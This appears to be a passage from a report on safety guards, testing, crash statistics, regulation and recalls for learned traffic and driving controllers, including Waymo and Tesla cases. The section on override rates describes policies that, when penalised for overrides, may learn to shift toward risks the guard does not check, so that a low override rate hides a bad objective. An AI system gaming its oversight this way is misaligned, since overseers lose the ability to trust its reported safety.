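In the most useful recent test, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a guard's assumptions wrong (*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*). They trained five policies to drive a simple simulated vehicle past ten obstacles to a goal, and guarded each policy with a barrier function based on braking distance. They then changed the vehicle's mass, braking force and engine force, and ran each policy 100 times per setting.

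With the original guard, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Giving the guard the correct values eliminated the collisions at every setting, without retraining. With weak brakes, though, the corrected guard had to be more cautious and intervened more often.

A guard that overestimates a real car's braking could allow a serious crash. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry might have a guard that assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared and waits until the last 75 metres to brake. If a wet road halves the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car would hit the lorry at about 76 kilometres an hour.

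In theory, a guard need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a guard can eventually do as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The proof requires a guard that prevents every violation and otherwise restricts the policy as little as possible. It therefore does not cover a guard that enforces a following distance based on cautious guesses about other drivers, which restricts the policy more than necessary.

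A guard can improve performance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained policies that also choose how long to wait before the next control update, since fewer updates reduce communication. Without the guard and its penalty, the intervals between updates were shorter by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and the policies controlled two of the three simulated systems much less steadily.

Evidence from road settings is thinner. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares a shield with ordinary automatic emergency braking in simulated valet parking, and gives an example in which the shield braked earlier and more gently. The wider field also warrants some scepticism. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published comparisons of safe training methods, they found that some gave the safe method easier starting positions or better tuning. After they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements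 disappeared.

### Whether policies come to depend on the guard

If a guard catches every mistake during training, the policy may never learn to avoid those mistakes. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 agents and evaluating them with the guard on and off. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, where the guard enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer. The table shows average success rates for one training algorithm and one type of Simplex guard:

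| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with guard | Success without guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The two-dimensional docking agents clearly came to rely on the guard, but the pendulum agents did not. Reliance also varied between agents trained in the same way but with different random numbers. A developer who finds that one policy does not depend on the guard therefore cannot assume the same of the next. Penalising interventions by the guard made dependence less likely but did not prevent it in the two-dimensional docking task.

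The way a guard corrects actions may be part of the explanation. In the lorry example, a policy that proposes accelerating at 2 and one that proposes holding its speed both end up braking at 1. Both receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which proposal was worse. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of the correction.

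Many researchers see no harm in a policy depending on its guard, because they intend the guard to stay on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies to cooperate with a guard and avoid unnecessary overrides, and treats using the same guard in training and in service as critical. A car maker that took this approach would have to retest the policy whenever it changed the guard, because the policy would have learned to work with the old one. Dependence also weakens the claim that the car has two layers of protection. If the radar behind the guard fails, a dependent policy may be far more dangerous than one that learned to drive without a guard.

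### What stays free inside the boundary

A guard rules out some actions, and the controller still chooses among the rest according to its objective. *FAITH* (2026) makes this separation a design principle. Its task policy maximises reward behind a safety filter, and the reward contains no safety term. This is reasonable if the filter covers every hazard, but a filter such as a following-distance rule would not stop a car from blocking the ramp or driving very slowly.

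The objective also affects how much the car depends on the guard's assumptions. A policy rewarded for progress will tend to drive at exactly the minimum distance, because a longer gap earns no reward. Human drivers may get that close only occasionally, but the learned car would do so constantly, so any error in the assumed braking would matter on every journey.

The filters in both *FAITH* and *Turning Safety into Competence* rely on trained networks. Such guards can handle robots too complex for a formula like the one for braking distance. But an assessor must then examine a second learned component with its own training objective, and the guard loses its main advantage, which was that a person could check it.

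Guards are also weak at predicting what other road users will do. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) calls accurate motion prediction essential to shielding and says it requires modelling complex interactions between road users. A guard that assumes no driver will make room may never let the car merge, but assuming that every driver will could let the car pull out in front of one who doesn't.

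Even the fallback can be dangerous. Flashing red lights are a good fallback at a junction because drivers can treat them as stop signs. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Flashing Operation* specifies red in all directions after a malfunction and warns that a mixture of colours can violate drivers' expectations. When a car's fallback is to stop in a motorway lane, no such convention protects it.

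If a false radar echo makes a guard brake at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, a driver behind who takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of about 49 metres to avoid a collision. If the guard braked at 4 m/s² instead, 6 metres would be enough, but the stopping distance would double when the obstacle is real. The engineers who design the fallback therefore have to weigh the risk of hitting a real obstacle against the risk of a rear-end collision after a false alarm.

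### Reading an override rate

Operators often report how seldom a guard steps in, as with the 98 per cent agreement on Interstate 24. An override rate counts the proposals that the guard rejected. It does not count the dangerous ones that the guard accepted. In these invented cases, each system makes 10,000 decisions:

| System | Dangerous proposals | Dangerous proposals blocked | Harmless proposals blocked | Override rate | Dangerous actions carried out |
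|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy, thorough guard | 20 | 20 | 80 | 1% | 0 |
| Poor policy, guard with too few rules | 500 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 400 |
| Good policy, overcautious guard | 20 | 20 | 1,980 | 20% | 0 |

The worst and best systems have the same override rate, so reviewers who credit only the guard for safety could approve either one based on that rate.

A high intervention rate is also hard to interpret. Stolz and colleagues found that a lighter vehicle or a stronger engine led to more interventions, but the vehicle reached its goal about as often or more often. By contrast, in one variant tested in *Learning When to Act*, the guard intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps and the system behaved like a conventional controller.

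The rate also depends on how engineers tune the guard. Consider a policy that approaches the lorry at a steady 30 metres per second and brakes firmly at 90 metres. The barrier guard with $\gamma = 0.1$ starts to override it at about 105 metres. The guard with $\gamma = 1$ would not override it until 78 metres, and the policy is already braking by then, so this guard never overrides it. A supplier could reduce the rate to zero by loosening the guard, without improving the driving.

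Training can also lower the override rate. If the reward includes a penalty for each override, the policy learns to propose fewer actions that the guard rejects. It may do so by driving more safely or by shifting to risks that the guard does not check for, and either change reduces the penalty. Because the override rate is then part of the training objective, a low rate is poor evidence that the objective was right.

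An assessor can also test the guard by feeding it deliberately dangerous proposals and counting how many it lets through. Jäger and colleagues similarly tested their Simplex design with injected faults. Recording the margin $h$ at every decision would show how close the car came to the boundary, even when the guard did nothing. Running the same recordings through a stricter guard would show which accepted actions merit further review.

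## Testing, field statistics and inferring objectives from behaviour

Running recordings through a stricter guard is one of several ways to test a learned controller. Developers usually start in simulation and end with a limited release on real roads, and each stage can expose different faults in the objective. Once the controller is in service, crash statistics measure some of its effects. Outsiders who cannot read the objective can try to infer it from the controller's behaviour.

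### From the simulator to the street

The slow cruise controller, which takes 56 seconds instead of 11 to regain its set speed, is a useful test case for each stage.

In a simulator, engineers can run millions of journeys and record anything, including how hard the cars behind a slow car have to brake. But if the simulated drivers always brake in time, the slow car will cause queues and no crashes.

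A scenario set is a fixed list of situations, each with a pass mark. It lets engineers change one thing at a time, as the researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. The set becomes much less useful if developers keep tuning the controller until it passes, because the pass marks then become part of the objective.

In a replay test, the controller receives sensor data from real drives, and engineers compare its choices with the driver's. The recorded car follows the driver's decisions whatever the controller proposes. If the driver accelerated at 1 metre per second squared and the controller asks for 0.2, the gap looks harmless in any single decision. The next comparison then starts from the speed the driver had reached, so the test never shows the 45-second delay that the controller's slower acceleration would cause.

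An open-loop test, such as the one on Interstate 24, runs the component on live data without letting it control traffic. This has the same weakness, but live data can include events that nobody thought to put in a scenario set.

In a limited release, the controller runs a few vehicles or junctions. Waymo, a US driverless taxi company, first drives with a specialist on board, then carries only employees with no specialist, and then opens the service to the public. In July 2026 it was preparing the employee stage in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. During a limited release, impatient drivers could start swerving round the slow car. A specialist who takes over whenever the car drives too slowly would hide the fault again, unless someone reads the takeover records.

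### Measuring what the reward left out

At any of these stages, a test can expose a bad proxy only if the testers measure something other than that proxy. If developers trained a signal policy to shorten queues, shorter queues show only that the training worked. The testers also need to measure outcomes that the reward left out, such as the longest wait, hard braking by other drivers or the number of pedestrians who cross on red. They should report these separately for each kind of road user and each location, because an average can hide a large loss to a small group.

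In this invented trial, a new signal policy replaces an old one at a junction:

| Road user | People per hour | Average wait before | Average wait after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-road drivers | 900 | 20 s | 12 s |
| Side-road drivers | 90 | 30 s | 60 s |
| Pedestrians | 10 | 30 s | 90 s |
| All drivers | 990 | 20.9 s | 16.4 s |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 21.0 s | 17.1 s |

The average wait for drivers falls by 22 per cent, while pedestrians wait three times as long. Adding pedestrians to the average barely changes the result, so the problem is visible only when each group has its own row. Similarly, a city-wide average could improve while one residential street fills with diverted traffic.

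Testers should choose which outcomes to measure before they see the results. With 20 outcomes and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one will look significantly worse by chance even if nothing has changed. If developers respond to a bad result by adding that outcome to the reward, the testers need a new outcome to measure, because the system is now trained on the old one.

### How many miles without a death

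Deaths are the outcome that people most want to measure, but they are too rare for most tests. Suppose they occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To be 95 per cent confident that a car's rate is below $\lambda$, a developer has to drive so far that a car with a rate of exactly $\lambda$ would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

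$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a figure often used for US roads, this comes to about 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4, which would require 214 to 272 million miles.

These distances assume that no deaths occur. If one occurs, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Showing that the car's death rate is less than half the human rate takes 550 million miles without a death. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the car is as dangerous as a human driver.

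Measuring the rate of less serious events takes much less driving because they are more common. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity collisions, and that a larger difference between two rates takes fewer miles to establish.

### Updates and rare-event simulation

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and receives new software every two months, so each version drives 20 million miles. If no one dies in those miles, the developer can conclude only that the version's fatality rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. The developer can add the miles of earlier versions only by arguing that the update did not make the car more dangerous. That is easy to argue for a corrected map but hard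 for a new reward function, which may change the car's behaviour in any situation.

Developers can compare the old and new versions on the same scenarios and look at common events, such as hard braking. For rare crashes, they can simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur and correct the result afterwards. If a situation $x$ has probability $p(x)$ on the road and $q(x)$ in the simulation, then after $N$ simulated encounters the estimated crash probability is

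$$\hat p_{crash} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\text{crash}_i]$ is 1 if encounter $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in 1 encounter out of 100,000, and the car crashes in 1 per cent of these cases. Ordinary simulation would need about a billion encounters to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator makes half of all encounters dangerous, it needs only about 20,000. Each crash is then weighted by the real frequency of dangerous encounters divided by the simulated one, $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$. The estimated crash rate is $100 \times 0.00002/20{,}000$, or one crash in 10 million encounters, which equals the true rate.

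This makes it practical to retest every update, but the estimate depends on knowing how often drivers cut in on real roads. It also leaves out any danger that nobody included in the simulator. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites work that uses reinforcement learning for safety validation. Simulated drivers trained to provoke crashes also have a reward, and somebody should check whether it leads them to dangers that occur on real roads.

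### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the largest set of field results for driverless cars. Its first study, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). A second peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95 per cent confidence interval, 87 to 99 per cent).

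The latest update uses the same methods and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes the human benchmark from police records and traffic volumes in the same areas, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The table compares the number of crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance with the number Waymo had, regardless of fault. The intervals account for uncertainty in Waymo's crash counts but not in the benchmark.

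| Type of crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| – between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| – front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| – with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| – with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| – with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

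The distance is close to the 275 million miles in the earlier calculation, but it does not by itself show that Waymo has passed that test, because Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries, the national death rate includes motorways, and the software and vehicles have changed over the years.

The intervals account for random variation, but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to include the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which raises the benchmark for these crashes by nearly half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74 per cent instead of 82.

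### The independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked, for each crash, whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Including the "maybe" cases, they counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. This rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

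This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver, because the result comes from a different team using a different method. The mileage data still came from Waymo, the only company that publishes enough of it. Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Compared with drivers of the latest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

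The details agree less well. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate only 35 per cent lower, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. When Teoh and colleagues count only injury crashes, the reduction is about 76 per cent. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the low figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. The benchmarks also differ, as Waymo expects 6.71 injury crashes per million miles from human drivers in San Francisco and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards busy central streets, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area.

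For cyclists, the choice of benchmark affects the conclusion even more. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 1.19 times the human one, but this was based on only three crashes, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo reports an 86 per cent reduction against a benchmark of 0.24 injury crashes with cyclists per million miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers had only 0.05 crashes with cyclists per million miles, including those without injury. Waymo's benchmark may well be fairer, because its taxis work where many people cycle. But against a rate of 0.05, its nine crashes would represent a reduction of only about a third.

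Injury figures are harder to interpret when some cars are empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 cars in the IIHS sample, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied this across all US operators by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, closing about 42 per cent of the gap.

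The companies also write the crash reports themselves. Jang used a language model to classify the texts and checked its results against the recorded points of contact. According to those records, the automated car struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way, even though its instructions were to use only the points of contact. Jang therefore used the recorded contact data for the main analysis of who hit whom.

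Critics also object to the comparison with average drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a car "safe". The result also does not carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's early driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers in San Francisco, while cars from Cruise, then a competitor, crashed significantly more often.

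It is still unclear from the independent data whether Waymo vehicles have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash, but human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in the same areas. At that rate, 50 million miles of driving would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and none about a third of the time.

### What a low crash rate says about the objective

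A low crash rate is strong evidence of how a car behaves in the road and weather conditions it drove in, but much weaker evidence of what the car optimises. The statistics reflect the whole system, including sensors, any hand-written rules and remote staff. A safety guard could be preventing crashes that a badly trained planner would otherwise cause. Even a reward that tolerates frequent crashes can produce a careful planner if careful driving also scores well.

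Crash counts omit some harms. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data do not count such vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes the kind of crash that the slow cruise controller would cause among the drivers behind it. The counts also omit blocked junctions and passes that frighten a cyclist without touching them. Waymo has also had to recall its software, so a low average crash rate can coexist with a specific fault.

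The mix of crashes is limited evidence about the objective. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest reduction in the table. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other drivers ran into them only 40 per cent less often, and the second difference could be due to chance. An objective that penalises hitting others but ignores being hit might produce this pattern, for example through abrupt braking. Sensible driving among inattentive people might also produce it, because a car has little control over who hits it from behind. One possible sign of a driving style that avoids hitting others but ignores being hit is that automated cars are stationary unusually often when another vehicle hits them. Jang found this in several other types of crash but not in rear-end crashes.

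An assessor would learn more about a vehicle's objective from a change of conditions than from more miles in the same conditions. If two objectives produce the same driving on dry streets, millions more miles on dry streets will not distinguish them. Waymo says that its benchmark cities have no appreciable snow, so results from those cities cannot show how its cars balance progress against caution on a slippery road.

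### Imitating a traffic signal

Outsiders often need to predict what a controller will do when its owner keeps its objective secret. For example, a bus company may want to know how much priority the signals give its buses. In *Inferring Traffic Control Policies with Supervised Learning*, Abohariri, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to predict a controller by imitating it. They used a published rule, Max Pressure, instead of a commercial system so they could check the answer. After a minimum green time, the rule gives green to the phase with the most pressure (incoming minus outgoing vehicles).

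The researchers simulated a junction with 20 detectors and recorded which phase the rule chose. They then trained six kinds of model to predict the choice, first from vehicle counts alone and then with speeds, queue lengths and detector occupancy added. The table shows how often three of the models predicted the phase correctly when given all the inputs. The arrival probability is the chance that a vehicle arrives in a given second.

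| Traffic | Logistic regression | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels used in training (0.10 to 0.20) | 99% | 97% | 75% |
| Heavier than in training (0.30) | 99% | 98% | 67% |
| Lighter than in training (0.05) | 74% | 62% | 27% |

The 99 per cent result holds for familiar traffic, but in light traffic the best model got one decision in four wrong, perhaps because several phases then have equal pressure and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. The imitation would be least reliable late at night, when a lone car may be waiting on a side road. Logistic regression did much better on a simulated network of five junctions, where it was right at least 98 per cent of the time at every traffic level.

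The team also ranked the inputs by their influence on each model. Vehicle counts had the most influence, which is correct for Max Pressure. But at the single junction, the seven most important inputs for logistic regression were all counts on outgoing lanes, while the top eleven for the neural network were all counts on incoming lanes. After training on all traffic levels, both models were right about 96 or 97 per cent of the time. A bus company might conclude from the logistic regression that the signals mainly avoid sending cars into full streets, and from the neural network that they mainly clear queues. The actual rule gives both equal weight. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring importance differently in the two kinds of model.

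Abohariri and colleagues present the method as a way to gain insight into hidden objectives. It recovered which measurements the rule uses, and that alone would help a bus company, but it is harder to find out why the controller uses them.

### When two objectives fit the same behaviour

Suppose an observer times the signals at a junction of two roads and finds that each road's share of the green always matches its share of the traffic. As in the Amap example, this split minimises the average wait per vehicle under simple assumptions. It also minimises the highest load on either road, measured in cars per second of green. For two roads, both objectives produce the same split at every mix of traffic, so the observer cannot tell from the timings which one the controller uses.

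At a junction where three roads take turns in a 100-second cycle, they separate:

| Share of traffic | Green with the lowest average wait | Green with the lowest peak load |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61 s | 50 s |
| 30% | 36 s | 30 s |
| 20% | 3 s | 20 s |

The first objective saves the average driver about 0.6 seconds and leaves the quietest road with three seconds of green. A real queue could not clear in that time, and pedestrians who cross during that green could not finish crossing. Someone who had inferred the wrong objective from two-road junctions would not expect such a short green.

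Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity and resolves it by adding an assumption, such as maximum entropy. An assessor can often do better by listing several plausible objectives, calculating the behaviour each would produce, and testing the controller in a situation where those behaviours differ. This requires access to the controller or a faithful copy of it. Someone without that access, such as a neighbour of the junction, can only wait for such a situation to occur.

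An observer can also mistake the effect of a guard for learned behaviour. Someone who watched only the signs on Interstate 24 might conclude that the policy had learned to match the speed of traffic, but a hand-written guard does the matching.

Observation is more useful for ruling objectives out. Timings from the three-road junction, for example, could disprove a supplier's claim that its signals minimise the longest average wait on any road. If the signals instead minimised the overall average wait, drivers on the quietest road would wait about 47 seconds on average and those on the busiest about 7. Splitting the green time equally would keep the average wait on every road to about 22 seconds.

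## Regulation, recalls and investigations

A regulator may have the legal power to demand documents showing a junction controller's objective, which someone timing the signals from the pavement can only guess at. Who has to examine a learned component, and when, depends on the country and on whether the component is in a vehicle or at the roadside. None of the main laws expressly requires an outside expert to approve a controller's reward function before the controller goes into use.

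### Europe's definition of a safety component

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI "intended to be used as safety components" in the management and operation of road traffic, so a traffic system is not high-risk merely because it uses AI. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

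Suppose a supplier sells a learned signal-timing module as an efficiency tool. The module decides how long each green lasts, and a conventional conflict monitor prevents conflicting greens. The supplier argues that the monitor performs the safety function and the module only reduces delay. One of the Act's explanatory recitals supports this argument. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. The conflict monitor fits that description well, but the timing module doesn't, because traffic lights cannot run unless something sets their timing.

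The road authority can reply by citing the other half of the definition. Suppose 600 cars an hour leave a motorway by a single-lane ramp that holds 43 cars, and the lights at its end let through 1,800 an hour while green. If the ramp's lights are green 35 per cent of the time, 630 cars an hour can leave and no lasting queue forms. If the module cuts this to 30 per cent because the main road is busier, only 540 can leave, so the queue grows by 60 cars an hour and reaches the motorway after 43 minutes. A fault that caused this would plainly endanger people.

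But the module in this example has no fault, because it gave more green time to the busier road, as its training rewarded. A supplier could argue that nothing failed or malfunctioned. If that argument succeeded, the Act would have the same gap as a hazard analysis that lists only broken parts. An authority could answer that a module which sends a queue back onto a motorway has failed at managing traffic, whatever its reward was. The classification is open to argument until a regulator or court settles it.

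The label "efficiency tool" can affect how a system is classified, because the Act determines intended purpose partly from the supplier's instructions and sales material. A brochure that also promised safer crossings would weaken the supplier's case. A speed-limit policy like the one on Interstate 24 would be much easier to classify, because slowing drivers before they reach a queue is a safety function whatever the supplier calls it.

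The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before putting it on the market, including a description of "what the system is designed to optimise for". For road traffic systems, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside assessor, though market surveillance authorities can ask for the documents later. If the module is not high-risk, the Act does not require the supplier to produce this description.

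These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for systems on the Act's list, including road traffic, and in August 2027 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Omnibus also changed other parts of the Act, so a supplier classifying a product now should use the consolidated text.

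The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval laws and applies almost none of its own duties to them directly. But when the European Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Car makers could therefore eventually have to document what their systems optimise, but that duty does not take effect for them on either of the new dates.

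### Approval before sale

Under type approval, a public authority examines a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. Many countries accept each other's approvals under a 1958 UN agreement, and a UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, writes the technical rules. Its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the Forum for a vote in June. Countries have six months to object to a regulation after the UN notifies them of its adoption, so this one could not enter into force, and no car maker could hold an approval under it, before about January 2027.

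Under the draft, the authority audits how the maker manages safety, assesses a safety case, and checks the vehicle on a track and on real roads. After approval, the maker has to monitor its fleet and report safety-relevant events. An official assessing the safety case can ask what the planner optimises, but will have to think of the question unprompted if the maker argues only from test results.

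EU law lets a national authority provisionally approve technology that existing rules do not cover, before the member states vote on it. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish press report, lists Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium as having provisionally cleared Tesla's driver-assistance system, and mentions speculation about an EU vote in December. Tesla has reportedly promised that its cars will exceed the speed limit by no more than 10 per cent. Driving 10 per cent faster lengthens the braking distance by 21 per cent. An official can object to that trade-off because the limit is an explicit number, which a learned cost function might not provide.

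The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles. A vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally", where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must publish safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The Act does not mention training objectives, but the criminal penalty would give a company a strong reason to disclose a training reward it knew was dangerous.

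### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, can check the certification afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day to examine the process and data on which Tesla had relied. The audit will also consider how far Tesla's certification depended on treating some federal standards as inapplicable. The federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights, and protection in a crash, so a car can meet all of them whatever reward its driving software was trained to maximise.

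NHTSA learns of many problems from crash reports. A 2021 standing order requires companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was in use. These reports can arrive late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. The order also does not cover a car that runs a red light without hitting anything, although this may be the earliest sign of a bad trade-off.

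If a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, the maker must recall it and provide a free remedy, usually an over-the-air update for software defects. The maker then files a public report that describes the defect and the remedy.

NHTSA has authority over motor vehicles and their equipment, but not over traffic signals or speed-limit signs. The Federal Highway Administration publishes the national manual that sets the appearance and meaning of signs and signals, and states adopt it. State and local road authorities choose the software, install it and decide whether it is safe enough. For projects funded by the federal Highway Trust Fund, they must also carry out a systems engineering analysis, which includes defining requirements and identifying test procedures. An engineer could include the reward function in that analysis, but the rule does not require it.

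In practice, the Tennessee Department of Transportation oversees the learned policy it uses on Interstate 24. If another state bought a policy trained with a bad reward, no federal agency could order its recall as a defective vehicle part. The state would have to notice the problem and switch the policy off itself.

### Seven conditions for not stopping

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates in city traffic while a human driver supervises. An early version had a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass a stop sign without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) contains Tesla's description of when it could do so:

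- the driver had enabled the function in the settings
- every road into the junction had a stop sign
- the car was travelling below 5.6 miles an hour
- the software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists either
- visibility was sufficient
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less

If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

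The function saved very little time. A car travelling at 5.6 miles an hour (2.5 metres per second) that brakes to a halt at 2 metres per second squared and accelerates again at the same rate loses 1.25 seconds, plus the time it stands still. Two of the function's conditions depended on what the software detected, and skipping the full stop left the sensors and the driver less time to notice a cyclist they had missed.

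Tesla released the function on 20 October 2020 and, according to the recall report, first met with NHTSA about it on 10 January 2022. Ten days later, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. It knew of no crashes or injuries. The remedy disabled the function.

The case is unusually clear because engineers had chosen the trade-off and written it as rules. The car behaved as designed, so the recall report points to a design goal rather than a perception failure, and the report contains no evidence of a learned objective.

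Tesla's next recall of FSD covered 362,758 vehicles and four kinds of behaviour, including driving through some junctions late in a yellow light and going straight on from turn-only lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported". Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to an update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers". A car might enter a junction late in the yellow because it misjudged the light, or because its planner scored braking as worse than going through. Neither the defect description nor the remedy shows which happened.

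### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

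Waymo explained the problem in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to get out of the way.

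Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles whose software ranked moving out of the way above staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November to remove this ranking. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 citations and no collisions.

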